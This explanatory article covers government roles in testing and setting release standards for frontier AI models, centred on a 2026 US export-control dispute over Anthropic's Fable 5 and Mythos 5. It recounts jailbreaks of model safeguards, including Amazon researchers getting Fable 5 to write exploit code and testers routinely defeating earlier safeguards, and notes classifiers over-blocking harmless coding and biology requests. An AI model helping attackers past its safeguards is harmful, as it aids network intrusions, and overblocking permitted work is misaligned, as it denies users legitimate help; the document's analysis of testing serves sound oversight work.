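# Government participation in setting standards for future frontier AI models

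## What is a standard for a future frontier model, and what can a government contribute to it?

Government participation in setting standards for future frontier AI models means that officials and AI developers agree, before a model is released, on how to test it and the terms of its release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The clearest American case dates from June 30, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls are legal requirements to get a government licence before giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", as quoted in Outlook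 Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

A promise about models that nobody has built yet matters because a rule about any single model goes out of date within months. When Anthropic launched the pair on June 9, it expected "more capable models arriving in the coming months", and the company's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, now lists two successors to Mythos 5. The size of the next improvement is also hard to predict. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmark results into one number), puts Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 at about 153 and Claude Mythos Preview of April at about 161. A gain of eight points had previously taken roughly six months. Those figures were read from a graph by eye, so the exact speed-up is uncertain, but a rule built around Opus 4.6 would have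 been badly out of date after about two months.

A government objection is also less disruptive before a model's release than after it. The June controls took two commercial models offline for 18 days, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Before release, the same objection would have caused a delay instead. But early promises are vague, because neither side can list the right tests for a model whose abilities are unknown. Spencer Fane also notes that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. Those June commitments were closer to a promise to negotiate a standard than to a standard.

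### One model, one test

Suppose a developer sells one model and is training a stronger one. The stronger one is a successor model, meaning a later and usually more capable model from a developer whose current model is already under discussion with a government. Officials worry that the successor will let people with little skill break into hospital networks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes a suitable experiment for the case of biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the experimenters measure how much the model raises the success rate.

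In a hacking example with invented numbers, 4 in 100 novices break into a mock hospital network unaided, and 7 in 100 do so with the current model's help. This test is an evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. While the successor is still in training, the developer and the officials agree on a capability threshold of 20 in 100. A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which extra duties or restrictions begin to apply. After training, 31 in 100 novices get in with the successor's help, which is above the threshold.

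So the developer has to add a safeguard, a measure that prevents or limits harmful use of a model. It might be a classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors each exchange and blocks certain requests. The novices try again with the classifier switched on, while skilled testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. If fewer than 8 novices in 100 now succeed, and the testers find no jailbreak that enables a wide range of attacks, the successor can go on general sale. This requirement is a release condition, something the developer must do or show before offering a model, or continuing to offer it, to a given group of users. Until then, only trusted partners may use the successor. These are organisations that receive a model before general release, usually to strengthen their defences.

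The novices take the test twice because a poor result with the safeguards on doesn't show whether the model is weak or the classifier is good. This is why developers often give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records. A release condition therefore applies to a model together with its safeguards and its users. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders with some of those safeguards lifted.

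Safeguards can also interfere with ordinary use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's new classifier blocked the jailbreak behind the June controls in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Whoever writes a release condition is therefore also deciding how much interference with ordinary use to accept.

### Three decisions inside a standard

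The hospital example involves three decisions that people tend to run together under the word "standard". The first is what to measure (novices' success at breaking in), the second is what result counts as too risky (20 in 100), and the third is what follows from that result (new safeguards, and restricted access until they work). Designing the break-in test is a job for engineers, but they cannot derive the threshold of 20 from it, because the threshold is a judgement about how much danger other people should have to accept. Someone must also have the power to enforce the safeguards and restrictions.

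A government can take part in one of these decisions and stay out of the others. The American government has done roughly this through three agencies.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is responsible for measurement. The department created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its published mission covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but does not include the power to stop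 a release.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, determines which AI models count as "covered frontier models". President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the director this role and has officials develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The label has very few consequences under the order. Developers of covered models may offer the government early access, and the order's section on these models cannot be read to authorise a mandatory licence.

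Finally, a government can impose consequences. On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national. BIS had not published a test or threshold from which Anthropic could have anticipated this. Its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

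The dispute that followed was mostly about the threshold for acting. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models on the market could do the same. Both statements can be true, and neither settles whether the result was bad enough to act on. Anthropic complained that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", which is fair, but the industry had not agreed on one either.

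### From advice to a licence

The useful way to rank forms of government participation is by how much say officials have over whether a model is released.

Advice is the weakest form of government participation. Officials publish guidelines or comment on a developer's plans, and the developer can ignore them. Part of CAISI's mission is to give this kind of advice by writing best practices and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

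Testing access gives a government a larger role. In pre-deployment testing, a government or another outside body evaluates a model before its release. CAISI signed agreements for this with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST, its parent institute in the Commerce Department, said CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The developer still decides what to do with the results, but officials learn about models before their release, which is very useful if they hold other powers.

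Officials who help write tests also help choose how models are measured. This matters more for future models than testing access does, because a good test can outlast the model that prompted it. In June, Anthropic offered to contribute evaluations and tools that the government could apply across the field, and to work with officials and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard. In a related project, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies began work on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easy the technique is to find. Officials might well rely on such a scale without having written any of it.

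Agreed release conditions go further, since they affect who gets the model and when. At the government's request, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". In the terms used above, Altman accepted a government role in measurement but objected to one in the consequence. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models both got the government's go-ahead before wide release, which it said would have been unthinkable only months earlier.

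A licence is the strongest form. A developer subject to a release condition can go ahead once it meets the condition, but one that needs a licence has to wait for an answer, so official inaction has the same effect as a refusal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June requirement as an unprecedented use of export controls on AI models and on access to them. The requirement covered only exports and foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

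### Voluntary standards, negotiated conditions and binding rules

How much say officials have in a standard is separate from what happens to a developer that refuses to follow it. A standard is voluntary if a developer can decline or abandon it without legal penalty. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) accurately calls its commitments "morally binding".

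A negotiated condition is a term that one developer accepts in return for something the government can grant or withhold. Lutnick's letter is a clear example. Anthropic made commitments and the Commerce Department lifted the controls, but the department "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if circumstances change or Anthropic does not keep its commitments.

A binding rule applies by law to every developer in a stated class, with a penalty for breaking it. The June 12 licence requirement only partly fits this definition. It was binding, with criminal penalties for violations, but it named one company and two models instead of covering a class of developers.

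The line between voluntary and mandatory standards is less clear in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the June 2 order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the processes it sets up, including classified benchmarks and a period of government review before release. Spencer Fane goes further and argues that the Anthropic episode makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice. That inference relies heavily on one company's experience, but the text of the order gives it some support. The clause against mandatory licensing limits only what officials may create under that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including export controls. A developer may stay out of the framework, but the Commerce Department can still demand a licence at very short notice.

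### What each side brings

Neither governments nor developers could write a good standard alone. Developers have the models and the people who know how to get the most out of them. In June, Anthropic committed to provide early access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work beside government evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

Governments can contribute knowledge of the threat, much of it classified. Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, recommended in Axios' *AI+ Government* starting from a specific threat scenario and past data on it, then measuring how much AI adds to a bad actor's abilities. In the hospital example, that requires knowing who attacks hospitals and how often they already get in. A developer can only guess at some of this. Governments also have legal power and a public mandate. The mandate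 matters most for setting the threshold, because a company can find out that 31 novices in 100 get into the network, but it has no mandate to decide that 20 would have been acceptable.

A mandate is less valuable when the public cannot see how officials use it. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), adds that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

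Cooperation this close can go wrong through regulatory capture or ad hoc control. Regulatory capture means that regulation shifts towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. Ad hoc control means that a government makes decisions about single models or firms without following a previously published rule. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) also used "ad hoc" to describe the administration's company-by-company interventions.

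A single arrangement can raise worries about both too much industry influence and too much official discretion. In August 2026 the administration agreed on a voluntary testing framework with a group of leading companies and chose not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that only a handful of companies took part in the discussion, and that smaller developers feared the result would entrench "government-approved" models from their larger rivals. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected to the government's role, calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime". According to Nolan's source, the framework covers "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, but defines neither term clearly. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing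 AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished, so a small developer could not check whether the framework would cover its next model.

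## How did governments come to test models before release?

On July 21, 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* limits any commitments about particular models to those "overall more powerful than any currently released models", and it names GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the released models. The companies' promises were therefore mostly about future models rather than the products they were already selling.

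That made the commitments an early but loose standard for future models. The text contains no way to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another. It also leaves open whether new models are compared with those of July 2023 or with the most powerful model released so far. The first reading covers almost every major model since then, while the second exempts a company whose model is only second-best.

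For models in scope, the companies promised red-teaming, in which skilled testers attack a model to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The testers would examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, and whether a model could copy itself. Some testers had to come from outside the company, but not necessarily from a government. The companies would also give officials information about dangerous capabilities and publish a report on the safety evaluations for each significant release.

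Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model. The companies also had not said whether outsiders would test the version about to be released or an earlier one that might still change in training.

### Britain's institute and the Seoul thresholds

Britain gave government staff the permanent job of testing models when it launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. That month it also hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where leading developers backed government testing of their next models. Britain renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute and its American counterpart use the names UK AISI and US AISI in their joint reports.

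At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. Companies were to set the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate".

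This was the first time a broad group of developers accepted a government role in deciding how much risk is too much, as well as in measuring risk. But the role was advisory, and the phrase "as appropriate" let each company decide when to consult governments. The reference to home governments also pointed OpenAI and Anthropic to the American government, even though the British institute was then doing much of the early testing.

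Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the British institute tested a "near-final" model and shared its results with the American institute, according to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Stein-Perlman suspected that the British institute's access was very shallow, because Anthropic had described its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal and had not said that the British testers could use them. Without these techniques, testers could have mistaken refusals for inability. Anthropic's omission is only weak evidence about what access the testers had.

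### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in August 2024

The American institute got its own access on August 29, 2024, when it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release and do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to work closely with the British institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

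The announcement contains no minimum testing period, no requirement that the tested version be the final one, and no power for the institute to delay a release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. A company could therefore launch a model the day after receiving an alarming test result without breaking any term that NIST announced. The institute gained early access to the models and a chance to persuade the companies.

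### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI soon tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before the company released the model on October 22, 2024. They published the findings four weeks after the release in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, though UK AISI kept its biological findings private.

Each institute ran its own tests, and together the tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Some tests were plain questions. In others, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools until it finished a task or ran out of steps. According to the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results for problems that might be limiting the model's performance. They fixed their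 prompts and test environments before running the full set.

They compared the new model with three existing ones: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. These were the main numerical results:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges, share solved | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level, share solved | UK | 36% | 29% |
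| Improving a machine-learning model, average score | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks, share solved | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks, share solved | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. In the American hacking test, scores of 32.5% and 35% are equivalent to 13 and 14 of the 40 challenges, so the two models differ by a single challenge. The institutes expressed uncertainty as a standard error, the spread of scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved, the standard error here is about 7 percentage points, almost three times the gap. A threshold near these scores would have been very hard to apply.

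In biology, the model did worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice research questions. But when the American testers let it use bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The model was the same in both cases, so its results depended partly on the tools the testers gave it.

Publicly known jailbreaks got past Anthropic's safeguards in most of the American institute's tests. The British institute, which also used private jailbreaks, found that it could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that their results were similar to those of earlier research on other companies' models.

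The institutes were unusually candid about the limits of their tests. They had tested a pre-deployment version of the model, and an updated one might behave differently. They expected ordinary users, with more time, to find better ways to use the model and to defeat its safeguards. The results may also understate the model's abilities, because the institutes spent far less on each task than a human would cost. They warned readers not to take the findings as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

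A second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December 2024. This time US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards.

### From a safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025 the Trump administration kept the American institute but renamed it CAISI and changed its priorities. The Commerce Department told the centre to develop evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These duties are an awkward combination because the office that looks for dangers in American models also has to defend their makers' interests abroad. The department also wanted CAISI to work regularly with BIS, the export control office that a year later imposed the licence requirement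 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

CAISI also worked on tests that it could reuse. Under a research agreement announced in February 2025, Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, developed a chemistry test called DualChem with the centre. The government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tried the test on roughly 30 frontier models. The best model answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and even models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale kept the test data private so that models could not learn it in training. This matters a lot for successor models, which developers can train on any test that is already public, deliberately or not.

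CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the earlier partners, but they presumably included OpenAI and Anthropic.

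These agreements went further than the 2024 memoranda in some respects. Evaluators from across the government could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts. Testing in classified settings let officials draw on secret knowledge of real threats. Developers also often supplied models with reduced safeguards, which addressed the problem Stein-Perlman had suspected in 2024.

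CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations may include some done after release, because the preceding sentence in the announcement covers tests both before and after release. It is also unclear how many separate models the evaluations covered.

The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or what controls might follow a bad result, as the May 2026 article *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted. Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the government's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the link first led to an error page and later redirected to CAISI's site. The removal doesn't show that the agreements lapsed.

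### Did CAISI stop publishing its findings?

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal article of June 9, 2026, which relied on unnamed sources. The Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the June 2 executive order. CAISI would keep testing and sharing results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, replying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

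Senator Ted Budd (2026) referred to "reports" of the instruction in a letter on June 26. He asked for CAISI's research to be public "to the extent possible" and noted that the new order had given the classified cyber benchmarks to other agencies, including the NSA. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and only copied in Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) helps explain that choice, as it relayed a report that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre around April.

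But CAISI did publish at least one evaluation after June, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which it released with the British institute on July 23. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. The testers ran the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

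So CAISI did not simply go silent in June. A pause that covered American models but not Chinese ones would fit the evidence better, although nobody in government has publicly described such a rule. CAISI's public work had already begun to focus more on Chinese models. The reports that Budd cited with approval were on DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and CAISI had published a similar evaluation of the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025.

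Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained to Lutnick that CAISI's latest reports no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan. He also asked why officials had blocked other assessments and taken down the page about the testing agreements. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that publication had stopped altogether.

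It is well established that CAISI's public output shrank in 2026, but the evidence for a direct order comes from anonymous sources, and the order's exact wording and scope are unknown. Keeping some results secret can be justified, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But that doesn't explain why CAISI couldn't publish summary scores for American models, as it did for Kimi K3.

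Outsiders also have reason to wonder how much testing the centre can do. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Collin Burns served as its director for four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

### Did testing change any release?

Government testing has led developers to fix problems in their products. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker could have used them to take over the systems the agent could reach and to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that American and British testers had found ways around its classifiers, including a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request, and that it had restructured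 its safeguards in response. Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in looking cooperative, but publishing them also meant admitting to real weaknesses.

However, fixing a product is a smaller step than delaying or withholding it. The ChatGPT Agent flaws were found after OpenAI had released the system. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet knowing that government testers could get past its safeguards. That was defensible, because the model's measured abilities were modest and other companies' safeguards were no better. Still, this is the best-documented case from the period, and the institutes' summary records no change to the model or the launch.

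Official statements about usefulness are much vaguer. In May 2026, NIST credited the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gave no example. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that American vetting has little influence over outcomes. That seems to understate its influence on safeguards, given the repairs of 2025, but seems about right for release decisions up to May 2026. The public record may be incomplete, since a company that postponed a launch after a bad test would have little reason to announce it.

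When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it held the model back from the general public and gave it to a limited group of organisations to look for security vulnerabilities. UK AISI's test results show that this caution was reasonable, but not that they caused it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI later tested the safeguards of Fable 5 too, during a dispute in which the Commerce Department had a power that none of the testing agreements had given it.

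## What happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and what was agreed about later models?

Before releasing Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic let the American government, the British institute and private testers attack the model's safeguards. They and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours on this in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

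Anthropic also thought it had the government's consent to the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told officials about the planned date several times and heard no objection. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a stronger claim from the company, that the government had explicitly approved the launch. The public record doesn't show which account is right.

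Some officials had already lost trust in Anthropic's choice of customers for its strongest models. Weeks earlier, the administration had approved 111 organisations to get Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

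### From launch to shutdown in three days

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Herrera and Nolan's sources said the subject came up on a call that Jassy had scheduled for something else. In Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, however, Cai and Haslett (2026) reported hearing that Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

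On Friday, June 12, senior officials discussed the model at the White House and then contacted Anthropic. Anthropic says officials called at about 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without providing further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls that day and argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross didn't accept this and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

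Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the rule. But the letter didn't identify the technical finding behind that fear, so Anthropic had to guess which jailbreak the government meant. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

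### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

The June 12 rule depended on who was using the model, whereas an exporter of computer chips mostly needs to know where they are going. American export law also counts giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic could therefore have broken the rule if a Canadian programmer at an Ohio hospital, or one of its own foreign employees, used the model.

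Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. For a partial shutdown, it would have had to guess each user's nationality and risk criminal penalties for wrong guesses, so the only safe way to comply was to cut off access for everyone.

It's tempting to see the worldwide shutdown as an accident of drafting, but a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) suggests otherwise. Amodei called Lutnick back that night, having realised that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was indeed the goal. If that account is right, the nationality rule was a product recall by other means. (Export control experts also questioned whether the law covers models that people only use remotely.)

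### How serious was the bypass?

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an exploit. The disagreement was over what this showed about the model's safeguards.

Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The same article reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Kessler, the head of BIS, later denied that the decision rested on Jassy's call. He told the House committee that it "was based on our evaluation of the risks" and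 named CAISI as the office responsible for such assessments, S&P Global reported.

Anthropic gave other models the same tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. These results are strong evidence that everything Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 that week was available to attackers elsewhere.

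Results from weaker models provide less evidence about the safeguard itself. A technique that obtains only something trivial has still bypassed the safeguard. To judge how worried to be, officials needed to know whether the same technique would also have worked for a harder and more dangerous task, and results from weaker models can't show that.

Anthropic replied to this worry by pointing to its "safety margin". It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a technique that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic put Amazon's technique in its mildest category of jailbreak, the kind that only gets into the margin. More serious kinds unlock one harmful behaviour or, in the case of a universal jailbreak, a whole class of them.

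Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the officials' reaction was "way out of line" with its contents. But according to Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic* (2026), she described the technique to another newspaper as a way past Fable's guardrails to the underlying model's broader abilities, which is closer to the officials' version. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, though it's unclear how many had seen the report.

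The published evidence supports Anthropic's position on the finding better than the officials'. Their claim of full access to Mythos-level hacking would be very serious if true, but they have not released a test that supports it. Anthropic's first account, on June 12, was also incomplete. It mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and the exploit code appeared in its June 30 account.

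Much of the officials' anger was about Anthropic's conduct rather than the bypass. David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything and had received no details to work from. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of June 2, but the framework in that order was voluntary and agencies hadn't yet built it. One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", but developers can't test their next models against that standard.

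The White House may have had another motive. A person familiar with the matter said it acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had got access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

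### What changed before the government let the models back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington over the weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks ended the next day without agreement. They later resumed with more agencies involved. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, went through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. A US official told Axios that the company arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and asked for more.

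This is the clearest sign in the episode that government testers influenced a safeguard. The account comes from one unnamed official, and nobody has published the standard that the first fixes failed to meet.

The main result was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports 99.9%, but Anthropic's post gives only "over 99%".) In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

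The figure applies to one known technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier works against variations that attackers invent later, which matters more for safety.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that within days of the model's return, some users complained that it was blocking harmless requests, such as basic biology questions, and restricting coding tasks. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work. The government's intervention stopped a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new, but it also made the model slightly less useful to people who fix software flaws. Anthropic later announced changes to the biology safeguards that it said would substantially reduce false alarms.

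According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own account would be stronger evidence, especially since the unnamed official said CAISI had rejected the first fixes. The two accounts can both be true, because safeguards can be strong against most attacks and still have a weakness that testers want fixed. But if CAISI did think that highly of the old safeguards, it is harder to explain why the models had to stay offline for so long.

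### The letters of June 26 and June 30

The government restored access to the models in two steps. On Friday, June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, called Annex A, while Fable 5 remained restricted. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The letter also dealt with the nationality problem by allowing the listed organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, to use the model.

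An approved list is a natural response to worries about who has the model, but it does little about a jailbreak. The June 26 letter therefore fits the suspicions about Chinese access at least as well as it fits Amazon's report.

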